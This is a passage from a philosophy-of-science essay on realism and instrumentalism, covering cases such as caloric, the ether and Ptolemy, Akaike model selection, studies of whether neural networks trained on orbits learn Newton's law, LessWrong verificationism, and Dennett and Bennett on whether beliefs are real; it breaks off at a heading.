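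The mistakes showed up in observations of size and phase rather than position. To get the Moon's position right, Ptolemy had to make its distance vary by a factor of almost two, so it should look nearly twice as wide at its closest as at its farthest. Its apparent width actually varies by about 14%. He also kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never appear more than half lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon.

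The caloric theory of heat is a more recent case. Many physicists around 1800 thought that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and cannot be created or destroyed. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had in effect assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it, which gives 280 metres per second at freezing point. Laplace argued that squeezed air releases caloric and warms up, so it springs back harder. His correction multiplies Newton's speed by the square root of γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is 1.4, so the corrected speed is 331 metres per second, which agrees with measurements.

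In 1824 Sadi Carnot treated heat as a fluid, called caloric, and compared its passage through a steam engine to water falling over a mill wheel. He concluded that the maximum efficiency of an engine depends only on the temperatures it works between, which is still a basic result of thermodynamics. But in the 1840s James Joule showed that stirring water warms it by an amount that depends on the work done. Work can therefore produce heat, and the fluid Carnot assumed does not exist.

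### What survives when a theory falls

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like these against a common argument for realism, the view that successful theories describe what exists. Realists argue that a theory's success would be hard to explain if the things it describes did not exist. Laudan listed about a dozen theories that succeeded by the standards of their time but described things that don't exist, including caloric, phlogiston and the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves. He argued that since theories can so often succeed while being wrong about what exists, we cannot infer from a theory's success that its objects exist. Some philosophers go further and conclude that today's successful theories are probably wrong about what exists too.

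One reply is to count only theories that predicted something new. This shortens Laudan's list, but it doesn't remove the ether. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the ether implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Hardly anybody expected this, but experimenters found the spot.

A better reply is that the parts of the old theories that produced the successful predictions have survived. John Worrall argued for this in 1989, using another of Fresnel's results. Fresnel derived equations for how much light a piece of glass reflects at each angle. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gives the same equations, and physicists kept them when they gave up the ether. Worrall concluded that a successful theory can be right about the structure of the world, meaning the relations its equations describe, and wrong about the things that stand in those relations. Ptolemy's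 ratio for Mars survived in a similar way.

Ladyman defends a version of this view. He thinks we should believe in the structure that our best theories track, including what would happen if conditions were different. He doesn't think this excludes objects, because an object like an electron cannot be separated from the laws that govern it.

We can sometimes pick out the successful parts of a theory without hindsight. Laplace's calculation depends on air warming when squeezed and having no time to cool before the wave has passed, but it doesn't depend on heat being a fluid. A careful reader could have noticed that in 1820. Carnot is a harder case, because his argument relied on caloric never being created or destroyed. Physicists had to find a new argument for his conclusion, and nobody in 1824 could have been sure that there was one.

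Laudan's examples also give less reason to doubt some higher-level things than to doubt hidden constituents. Caloric, phlogiston and the ether were supposed to underlie behaviour that people could already measure. When physicists abandoned caloric, they kept temperature, heat capacity and the flow of heat from hot to cold. They had been wrong about what heat was, but the higher-level description needed only one major correction, to allow for heat produced by work.

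### When a false model predicts better than a true one

A false model can even predict better than a true one. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, brought to philosophers' attention a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that explains how this happens. When we adjust a model's parameters to fit some data as closely as possible, we partly fit them to noise that will not recur. The model therefore looks better on those data than it will on new data. Akaike showed that, under fairly general conditions, the difference averages about one unit of log-likelihood for each adjustable parameter. This suggests the estimate

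predictive accuracy ≈ log L − k,

where L is the likelihood, the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters.

Suppose we want to estimate the means of two groups, which are actually 0 and 0.2. We take n measurements from each group, and they vary around the group's mean with a variance of 1. We could estimate a separate mean for each group, or pool all the measurements and use one mean for both. The pooled model is false because the groups differ. Its estimate averages 0.1, which is off by 0.1 for each group and adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error however large n is. But the pooled mean uses twice as many measurements as each separate mean, so chance affects it less. The expected squared error for each group is 0.01 + 1/(2n) with the pooled mean and 1/n with separate means.

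| Measurements per group | One pooled mean | Two separate means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.001 |

The false model predicts clearly better with ten measurements per group, but with a thousand, its error is more than ten times as large as the true model's.

Akaike's formula tends to give the right choice in both cases. Separating the groups adds one parameter, so the model with separate groups scores better only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The average rise is 0.5 + 0.01n, which is 0.6 with ten measurements per group and 10.5 with a thousand. The rise varies between samples, but with ten measurements per group the pooled model scores better about 80% of the time.

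Higher-level categories often merge different things in this way. If a merged category predicts better than two separate ones, the two kinds of thing may be alike in the relevant respect, or we may have seen too few of each to measure the difference. We can find out which by collecting more data. If the true means were equal, pooling would halve the expected error at every sample size. Similarly, states A and B in the original three-state chain move to C with exactly the same probability, so merging them never makes predictions about C worse. If a merged category's advantage disappears as we collect more data, the advantage was due to the small sample and was not evidence that the two kinds were alike.

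Forster and Sober recognised that the formula can be cheated. Suppose the two samples average −0.3 and 0.5, and someone then proposes that the true means are exactly those values. This proposal fits as well as any model with two means, and the formula subtracts nothing from its score because it has no adjustable parameters. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only for models that we had some reason to consider independently of the data. Most of the endless patterns that McAllister finds in every data set would fail this requirement.

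### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict well without understanding, in a case where they knew the true law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a neural network with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the earlier ones. The training data contained no forces or masses.

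The network predicted very well on systems it had not seen, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They reasoned that a network that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. They therefore fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a new task. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

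Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the laws leave out distance, and none includes both masses. With a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

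The same researchers trained other networks on the moves of the board game Othello and found a hint of what networks may learn instead. These networks nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reproduce the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network seemed to be merging boards that were equivalent for its immediate task. Merging boards in this way is a coarse-graining, but keeping only the legal moves would not give a closed level, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves a turn later.

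### Was it a fair test?

The comparison method had an easier task than the network because it received the masses directly. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network often could not infer that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses are constant within an orbit, the network then had to account only for distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but still recovered an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

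More seriously, the network had little reason to learn about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pulls on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century without a theory of gravity, and anyone who fits the right ellipse to one of these simulated orbits can predict it as well as someone using Newton's laws.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that networks can learn either description. They first traced part of the original failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal map of the bins was too rough to give the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

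Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many earlier positions the network was given. With a hundred, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Two recent positions are enough to estimate a planet's position and velocity, which are needed to apply Newton's law, but make it hard to fit an ellipse.

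The network that saw a hundred positions predicted orbits better, because fitting a long stretch of the path makes it less sensitive to noise. Accuracy alone would therefore favor the network that represented forces less well. Neither network was wrong about these orbits, since Newton's law implies that a single planet follows an ellipse. Describing the orbit by an ellipse and describing it by forces would give different predictions if a third body pulled the planet off course. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by calculating where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregularities in the path of Uranus, which they could not have done by fitting ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

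Fine-tuning may also have damaged what it was meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but estimated the force from a weighted sum of the trained network's internal activity, without changing the network. Across fifty sets of orbits with unfamiliar conditions, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own answers had a correlation of 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance while learning to fit them.

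This is good evidence that the network contained more information about forces than the first test had found. It doesn't show that the network used that information to predict orbits, because Internò and colleagues chose the weights by training on true forces. The formula they recovered was also only partly right. It added another term to a 1/r² term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. Their results from a simulated supernova show that fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and the weighted sums recovered hardly any information about its energy, but a fully fine-tuned network estimated the energy with a correlation of 0.71 because it had learned to do so during the test.

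Results also depend on the original training. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) scored the direction of the predicted force on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A network trained on plain positions scored 0.34. A second network, which received positions relative to the star and was trained to track how its representation of each planet changed over time, scored 0.54. The second network also did better when they doubled the star's mass. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because a heavier star pulls harder but in the same direction.

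Given these criticisms, Vafa and colleagues were probably too quick to conclude that the network had only a collection of makeshift rules. But they were right that its accuracy on new orbits could not show whether it had learned about forces. The later researchers also had to use other tests to find out.

### Similar cases, new conditions and interventions

The network's 99.99% is its accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. A harder test is to change the conditions, for example by making gravity stronger. A third test is to intervene by changing one thing directly, then check whether the model predicts what follows.

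Models that predict equally well under familiar conditions can differ greatly under new ones. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) compares two models of a fluid, both trained at one strength of gravity. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, one model stayed as accurate as before, while the other's error rose from 0.00003 to about 1. The successful model had been built to treat gravity as a separate factor, so it did not learn to do this. If the researchers had tested only at the original gravity, the other model would have looked sound too.

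*NewtPhys* (2026) trained small add-ons to existing vision networks to estimate gravity from videos that all showed Earth's gravity. An add-on that always gave Earth's value would have been perfect on these videos. The add-ons were then tested on videos in which gravity's strength ranged from a tenth of Earth's to about twice Earth's. Their estimates of direction stayed accurate, since gravity still pointed downwards, but their estimates of strength became much worse.

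A model can predict accurately under new conditions and still be wrong about causes. A barometer's needle falls before a storm because air pressure drops before the storm and moves the needle. Someone who believed that the falling needle caused storms would predict them well in other cities and seasons. They would discover their mistake if they pushed the needle down by hand and no storm followed. Their predictions had worked only because the needle usually moves with air pressure, and pushing it by hand breaks that connection.

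Interventions therefore give the best evidence of the three, where they are possible. A result supports an object's existence only to the extent that we would not expect that result without the object. A false model can rely on whatever usually goes together in the data, so its success on similar cases is unsurprising. New conditions break some of these associations, and a well-chosen intervention breaks the particular one that a rival explanation depends on. Radio astronomers confirmed the source of the perytons by producing the signals on purpose, which they did by opening a microwave oven before it had finished.

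A program can do a task well without this kind of accuracy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole hinged to a moving cart. Each program contains a model that predicts the effects of its actions. Some programs that worked from camera images performed well even though these predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. In one type of program, other learned parts made up for a poor model. When the researchers made it plan with the model alone, its performance with the pole and with a pendulum fell sharply.

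Newton could not intervene on the planets, so he had to test his theory under new conditions. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration calculated from its orbit. A formula that only summarised the planets' paths would have given no reason to expect this relation between the Moon's acceleration and a falling stone's.

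We can intervene on a thing successfully and still be wrong about what it is. Supporters of the caloric theory, which treated heat as a conserved fluid, often mixed hot and cold water and correctly predicted the final temperature. The theory gives the right answer when heat only passes from one body to another, but fails when someone produces heat by doing work, as Joule did. The mixing experiments were good evidence that something measurable passes from hot bodies to cold ones, which physicists still accept, but not that it was a fluid. Similarly, an engineer who heats one end of Wallace's box and correctly predicts the resulting currents has good evidence that the temperature and the flow are real, but very little evidence about what the fluid is made of.

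## Is there more to being real than predicting well?

An instrumentalist can accept an engineer's correct prediction of the currents in a heated fluid and still ask what calling the flow real adds. On the internet forum LessWrong, a user called shminux has long argued that it adds nothing. On this view, we have observations and layers of models that predict further observations, so it is "models all the way down". A model is useful if it predicts accurately. The words "real", "exists" and "true" add no predictions, so shminux prefers to do without them.

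Physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics describes one world or many. In shminux's view, they should use the standard version to calculate how particles scatter and the many-worlds version to think about where quantum behaviour gives way to classical. They should stop asking which is true unless somebody finds an observation that could decide it. On this view, a unicorn is an excellent model of what people see in a toy shop, though a poor one of what they see in a field. Even the external world is just one more model, helpful in some situations and a hindrance in others.

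shminux applies this instrumentalism to every level, so atoms, beliefs and nations have the same standing, each as part of a model that works within limits. Someone who thinks that only atoms exist, by contrast, treats fluids as fictions. A model of quarks is as useless for predicting an election as a model of voters is for predicting a collision in an accelerator. On shminux's view, higher levels are as real as microphysics only in the sense that models at both levels predict well.

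The LessWrong post *This Territory Does Not Exist* reaches a similar conclusion from strong verificationism, the view that a belief is meaningless if it doesn't affect what anyone should expect to experience. Suppose someone describes a world with its own physics and history, says that nothing can pass between it and ours, and insists that it really exists. The claim that it exists changes nobody's expectations, so the post calls that claim meaningless.

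The post applies the same reasoning to our own world, using Yudkowsky's example of a bowling ball dropped from a roof 120 metres up. From the height and the strength of gravity, we can work out that the sound of the crash will reach the roof after about 5.3 seconds, including a third of a second for the sound to travel. Adding that the building really exists does not change the answer. According to the post, people can still say "electrons exist" as shorthand for expecting what a model with electrons predicts, and the argument does not apply to mathematics.

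A follow-up, *The Short Case for Verificationism*, starts from the possibility that every mathematically possible world exists. We cannot rule out that we live in such a multiverse. If we do, the argument goes, we exist in many worlds at once, and claims about what "our world" contains are meaningless. These premises show at most that such claims might be meaningless. Even that seems too strong, since someone who has forgotten which city they are in can still sensibly wonder whether it is raining outside.

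### Van Fraassen's line

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which he set out in 1980, is more moderate. He takes theories literally, so "there are electrons" means what it appears to mean and is either true or false. But scientists who accept a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. They can stay agnostic about the rest. He counts a thing as observable if a person in the right place could perceive it unaided. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but electrons do not.

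Van Fraassen lets us believe in water, because we can see it, while suspending judgement about its molecules. This is the opposite of believing in atoms but not fluids. He does not favour higher levels in general, though, because nobody can see a desire or a rate of inflation either.

The philosopher Arthur Fine objected that this position is circular. Van Fraassen lets science determine what is observable, as Rouse explains in *Arguing for the Natural Ontological Attitude*, so we have to believe some science before we know which parts of science to believe. Van Fraassen could reply that what people can see is an observable matter, so he needs to believe only the observable consequences of theories about light and eyes. That may break the circle, but it doesn't explain why the limits of human eyesight should matter so much to what we believe. If we had eyes like microscopes, he would have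 to let us believe in bacteria that he now tells us to be agnostic about, on much the same evidence.

### Does partial success point to a perfect model?

In a 2019 exchange on LessWrong, a user argued that the success of science is evidence against shminux's position. The user defined belief in an external reality as the belief that some model within our reach can predict all further observations perfectly. If such a model exists, physicists should one day find it, and no experiment would surprise them after that.

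This definition combines three claims: that something determines what we observe, that a perfect model of it exists, and that we could find that model. The first could be true even if the other two were false, so a realist does not have to defend them all.

The critic then argued that our present models are more than 99% accurate, and that this would be a coincidence if no perfect model existed, like a student scoring 95% on a test by guessing. The chance of guessing that well on a hundred true-or-false questions is less than one in 10²², which rules out luck, but shminux had never said that scientists were lucky. A student can score 95% by knowing most of the material, and a model can succeed by capturing some of the regularities in the world. Someone who knows the bar code pattern can predict 75% of the dots in a frame with 25% noise. That accuracy is not a coincidence, even though nobody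 can do better if the noise is truly random.

The critic could call a model perfect if it gives the right probability for every outcome, as "bar code with 25% noise" does. But a series of models can also keep improving without ever reaching a perfect one. For example, fractions can get closer and closer to π, but none equals it. The fraction 22/7 is off by about 0.0013, and 355/113 by less than 0.0000003. A short computer program can generate π to any number of digits, so π does have an exact model if we allow programs as well as fractions. But there are only countably many programs and uncountably many numbers, so most numbers have no program that generates their digits. The world might be like one of those numbers, with no perfect model even in the richer set.

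The comparison with π does not entirely favour shminux. No fraction equals π, but π is a definite number, and each fraction differs from it by a definite amount. Similarly, the absence of a perfect model would not show that there is nothing for our models to describe.

The critic also pointed out that theories have been improving for millennia, and took this as evidence for an eventual theory of everything. Shminux replied that continued progress doesn't imply an endpoint. Models might improve forever, or progress might stall because the computation needed grows exponentially with accuracy. Building better models might also create new observations and even change what we think of as fundamental laws.

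The first possibility is coherent, as the fractions show. The second could stop scientists. If each extra decimal place took ten times as much computation, a computer a million times as powerful would provide only six more places. But a perfect law can exist even when prediction is difficult. The doubling map has a perfect law that fits on one line, but nobody can forecast it far ahead without extremely precise data. There is no evidence for the third possibility, and if discoveries did change the laws in some regular way, scientists would have that regularity to discover too.

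Shminux also took the failure to find a final theory after millennia of trying as evidence that none exists. This is weak evidence, because we would expect the same failure if a final theory existed but was hard to find. The critic's evidence is also weak, because theories could improve steadily whether or not there is a final one. Overall, shminux made the stronger case about the perfect model, without claiming that such a model is impossible. But the critic had chosen a version of realism that is unusually hard to defend.

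### What determines the results?

Yudkowsky argues for an external reality from his failed predictions, so his argument does not require a perfect model. In a passage that *This Territory Does Not Exist* quotes, he says that he sometimes strongly expects one thing and then something else happens. He therefore needs different names for whatever determines his predictions, which he calls "belief", and whatever determines his experimental results, which he calls "reality".

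According to the post, "reality" is only a convenient word for keeping track of errors in our beliefs. If we want to give it a meaning, we can use it for a set of beliefs that would never conflict with experience. In shminux's view, we don't need to assume that something further determines the results. When asked how the results come about, shminux replied that realists can't say how reality came about either.

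Every explanation stops somewhere, but the post's definition depends heavily on the word "would". Suppose nobody ever drops a ball from a particular roof. If only actual experiences count, believing that the fall would take five seconds does as well as believing that it would take fifty. If the experiences people would have had also count, then something settles what those experiences would have been. It can't be an actual experience, because there was none, or a belief, because beliefs about the fall can be wrong. Yudkowsky uses "reality" to mean little more than whatever settles this.

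A verificationist could give up claims about what would have happened, but predictions are useful largely because of such claims. An engineer who decides against a thinner beam needs to know that it would have broken.

Other critics objected that a prediction can't be wrong unless there is something for it to be wrong about. Shminux replied that there is only observed error. If the forecast is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 23, the error is just the 3-degree difference. If we suspect the thermometer, we can compare it with others. This reply works for any forecast that somebody checks, so the objection doesn't show that instrumentalism is incoherent.

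Questions that nobody can check are harder. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) says that Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused killer of President Kennedy, either was or was not in league with Jack Ruby, who shot Oswald. There is a fact here even if no investigation ever discovers it. An instrumentalist could say that the question is about what evidence would turn up, but that answer uses the word "would" again. All the evidence might also have been destroyed.

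Dennett also imagines someone secretly moving Belgium's gold reserves out of Fort Knox. The reserves would keep steadying the economy as long as everyone believed they were there, so an economic model that included gold in the vault would predict as well as before. An instrumentalist can point out that anyone who opened the vault would notice the difference. But if nobody ever opens it, only a realist can straightforwardly say that the model has become wrong.

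Verificationism is hardest to accept when it is applied to other people. The post acknowledges that, by its standard, the question of whether others have inner experiences is meaningless, and that this complicates the case for altruism. Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship founding a colony so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any message from returning. Whether the colonists live happily can't affect what anyone on Earth experiences. The post says that everything presumably "adds up to normality" in such cases, but doesn't explain how. Someone who pays for the ship wants the colonists to exist and be happy, and a model that contains happy colonists wouldn't satisfy that wish.

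### Would the success of science be a miracle?

The 2019 critic's appeal to coincidence resembles Hilary Putnam's more careful argument, from the 1970s, that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) notes that many regard this as the most powerful argument for scientific realism. The argument requires only that successful theories be approximately true, so it doesn't depend on a perfect model. In *What Is "Realism"?* (1975), Putnam credited Richard Boyd with what he thought was the best explanation of a related idea, that scientific knowledge converges over time.

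Van Fraassen answered that the success of science is no miracle, because scientists discard theories that fail. This explains why we have successful theories, but not why a particular theory goes on succeeding. Suppose that 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all ten right, and selection fully explains why we can find such a person. But that person will probably get only about five of the next ten right. Good scientific theories continue to succeed after we have selected them, including in new kinds of experiments.

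An instrumentalist can say that observations have followed simple patterns so far and that we should expect those patterns to continue. The *This Territory Does Not Exist* discussion adds that "the universe exists and is simple" explains no more than "simple formulas predict observations well". This is right about such a general statement, but realists do better with particular cases. If molecules exist, it is no surprise that several unrelated ways of counting them give the same number, whereas someone who treats molecules only as a device for prediction has to accept the agreement as one more regularity.

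Fine's more fundamental objection is that the realists' argument assumes what instrumentalists dispute. Realists infer that theories are true because their truth would best explain their success, but instrumentalists deny that explaining something well is a reason to believe a theory. Rouse reports that Fine compares this to using set theory to prove that set theory is consistent, which should not reassure anyone who doubted it.

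Fine's objection shows that the argument can't persuade someone who rejects this kind of inference entirely. Instrumentalists have a similar problem. They expect models to predict well in future because models have done so in the past, and they can't justify this without relying on past success again. When a critic pointed out this circularity, shminux accepted it and replied that the realist's assumption of a predictable universe was just as circular. If such circularity is acceptable for prediction, Fine's objection alone isn't enough reason to reject it for explanation. The stronger reason for caution is that some successful theories, such as the caloric theory, were wrong about what exists.

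If the success of molecular theory is evidence for molecules, the success of fluid mechanics should be evidence for fluids, so the argument from success doesn't favour microphysics. Someone who believes only in atoms can reply that the atoms already explain why fluid mechanics works, but anyone who gives this explanation accepts that fluid mechanics is approximately true in the cases where it works. The atoms explain its success by making the density, temperature and flow change almost exactly as it describes.

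### Accepting science as it stands

In *And not anti-realism either* (1984), Fine defended what he called the natural ontological attitude. He thought we should accept well-confirmed scientific results in the same way as we accept the evidence of our senses, without adding a theory of what their truth consists in. He therefore rejected both the realist claim that theories correspond to a world independent of our minds and the antirealist claims that truth is really a kind of agreement or that we should believe only in observable things. According to Alspector-Kelly's *The NOAer's Dilemma* (2020), Fine thought that realists and antirealists had enough in common for the shared part to stand alone.

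Dennett adopted this attitude in his essay on real patterns. He asked only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and left open the ultimate status of both. Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland can each defend his view of beliefs without saying anything about the ultimate nature of electrons. Fodor held that beliefs are real because there are sentence-like structures in the brain, and Churchland held that there are no beliefs.

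If we adopt Fine's attitude, we should accept that water exists as readily as we accept electrons, because scientists have confirmed it at least as well. His attitude also allows for distinctions that shminux's single standard of usefulness does not easily capture. Engineers find the ideal gas equations very useful, but they regard the ideal gas as a simplification and the air in a cylinder as something that exists. We can respect that distinction without a general theory of existence.

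Rouse doubts that Fine can avoid philosophy so easily. Fine asks us to trust scientists' judgement about particular cases without any general justification. But his opponents think that judgement does need a general justification, so he too assumes what he should be arguing for. Rouse thinks Fine would do better to admit that he has a philosophical position and to defend his view that nobody can explain truth in terms of anything simpler.

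This criticism matters less for a comparison between levels than for realism in general. Dennett needs only the conditional claim that if electrons are real, so are some higher-level things. A realist and an instrumentalist could both accept it, as long as they apply the same standard at each level. Van Fraassen would not, since he applies a different standard to what we can see. The attitude also helps little where scientists themselves disagree, as psychologists and neuroscientists do about whether beliefs exist.

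### Structure before objects

Wallace offers a more definite interpretation of science. Quine's rule for deciding what exists treats a theory as a set of sentences about objects and their properties. In *Stating structural realism* (2021), Wallace argues instead that the content of a physical theory lies mainly in its mathematical structure and in how that structure represents physical systems. He thinks a theory, like a map, can represent the world without first being translated into sentences.

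The density of the fluid in his box shows the difference. If ρ is the density at each point, the mass of a region is

M = ∫ ρ dV,

the density added up over the region's volume. One philosopher may say that density is fundamental and mass follows from it. Another may say that regions fundamentally have masses, and that the density at a point is what mass divided by volume approaches as the region shrinks. In English these are rival accounts of what the world contains. In the mathematics they are interchangeable, and no fluid dynamicist needs to choose between them. Wallace does not think that one of them must be secretly correct.

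Talk of objects is therefore secondary. It is our most helpful way of putting a successful theory into words, and it can be true, but it does not describe a deeper layer of fact than the mathematics does. The best description refers to atoms at the atomic scale and to fluid at a larger scale. Physicists seldom need to combine descriptions from two scales, but they do when they say that a subatomic particle left a trail in the vapour of a cloud chamber.

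On this view, the scattered atoms need not be identical to the continuous fluid. It is enough that some variables in the atomic theory approximately obey the Navier-Stokes equation by themselves. Wallace stresses that this fact is not pragmatic. Human convenience affects how we word the theory, but not whether the equation holds. Unlike shminux, he also believes that successful theories correctly represent features of the world that nobody can observe.

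*On Mathematics as the Language of Physics* argues that Wallace draws stronger conclusions from mathematics than he is entitled to. Even if equations can represent the world without language, they may still represent objects and properties. To show that they represent only structure, Wallace would have to show that we can't translate them faithfully into sentences. Physicists have found pairs of theories that seem mathematically equivalent although one has an extra dimension of space. Wallace infers that there may be no answer to how many dimensions space has at the deepest level. The paper replies that the number of dimensions is itself a mathematical matter, so the theories still differ even if we consider only structure.

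The paper also discusses what gives a model its content. Almost any system has some structure that matches a given model, so something has to determine which match we mean. Wallace appeals to how physicists use the model. But if only the uses that improve its predictions count, the paper argues, the result is a "thinly veiled empiricism". If other uses count too, such as explanation, then two mathematically equivalent theories may differ in content after all. This is a serious problem for Wallace, because the first option would reduce his position to something close to van Fraassen's or shminux's.

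Still, the criticism applies to atoms as much as to fluids. If theories do describe objects directly, the atomic theory describes atoms and the fluid theory describes a fluid. We would again face the old puzzle of how the two fit together, but that would not be a reason to keep the atoms and discard the fluid.

Wallace is more tentative outside physics. Biologists and psychologists state most of their theories in words, so he can't treat those words as a gloss on the mathematics. He suspects that their language may still make sharper distinctions than the facts support. We could understand everything about viruses, for example, and still find no answer to whether they are alive. But he clearly accepts that beliefs exist, because describing people in terms of beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour fairly reliably, and the best statement of that description refers to beliefs. As with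 atoms, he claims only that they exist at the scales and in the circumstances where the description works.

This makes beliefs as real as atoms only if describing people by their beliefs and desires is reliable. Physicists can support the corresponding claim about the fluid with measurements and a derivation from its atoms. Nobody has derived beliefs and desires from the workings of neurons, so the case for them depends much more on how well they predict what people do.

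## How accurate are mental and social descriptions?

If you throw a brick at someone, they will probably duck. Anyone can predict this by assuming the person sees the brick and doesn't want to be hit. As Dennett points out, nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the nerve signals from the eye to the muscles. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining behavior by beliefs and desires folk psychology. Dennett compares five views on whether such beliefs are real.

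Fodor holds the strongest form of realism. He thinks beliefs are real only if sentence-like structures in the brain match them. He also thinks folk psychology makes mistakes because other processes interfere with an orderly one underneath, just as noise covered the perfect bar code in Dennett's frames. Donald Davidson is also a realist, but he looks for the pattern in what people say and do. He compares two equally good accounts of someone's beliefs to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give the same temperature different numbers. Dennett's "mild realism" allows two equally good accounts to conflict, as in the case of Ella. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only for the people who see it. Churchland denies that beliefs exist and expects neuroscience to replace folk psychology.

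Fodor, Dennett and Churchland agree that folk psychology predicts well, and Churchland even called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". They disagree about why it works. Fodor thinks beliefs are stored in the brain as sentences. Churchland and Dennett think the brain's state is far more complicated than any sentence, and that beliefs look definite because people have to reduce that state to separate words when they speak. Dennett adds that orderly behaviour doesn't require written rules. A bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics, though those principles aren't written anywhere in the bird, because natural selection favours wings that work.

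Both explanations fit the same successes, so those successes aren't evidence for one over the other. Fodor needs evidence from the brain, and Churchland needs neuroscientists to find a better pattern. Dennett grants that a complete neural description would predict more, but he expects it to be so laborious to use that hardly anyone would switch.

Rorty could say that folk psychology only seems to succeed because its users encourage one another. Dennett replies that astrologers do this too, yet nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns, though some have by selling them. Betting is a fair test, but Dennett gives no measured success rate for folk psychology. The closest he comes is a remark that treating a chess opponent as a rational player usually rules out only 90% of the legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, that leaves three, so someone who picked one of them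 at random would be right about a third of the time, compared with one time in thirty for someone guessing among all the moves.

### What a thermostat wants

Predictive success can't be enough to show that something has beliefs, because attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat also predicts its behavior. We could say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. If the thermostat works properly, this account predicts everything it does. Dennett is willing to talk this way, but Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects that such talk needs a justification and that a thermostat doesn't supply one.

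Under Bennett's unity condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers everything it does, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal hunts rabbits by chasing, digging or waiting, depending on where it is. The situations look and smell different, and the movements differ too, but in every situation the animal can do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. A physiologist could explain each episode separately but would have no reason to group them, or to predict that the animal will somehow go after the next rabbit.

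Animals also make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark the size of a fly. Bennett therefore requires only that each situation seem to the animal like one in which food is available. He uses the same method to work out what an animal is thinking. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby. The second explanation is justified only if the companions can use that information in several ways, and the monkey calls when any of those uses would be useful.

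The unity condition serves much the same purpose as Ladyman and Ross's requirement that a real pattern be indispensable. "The switch closes below 65 degrees" predicts everything that the thermostat's supposed desires predict, and it is simpler. Bennett accepts that things can meet the condition to different degrees. A control system that keeps an office at 65 degrees by running a boiler, opening vents or lowering blinds would meet it slightly, and a person meets it very fully.

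### Ten million choices

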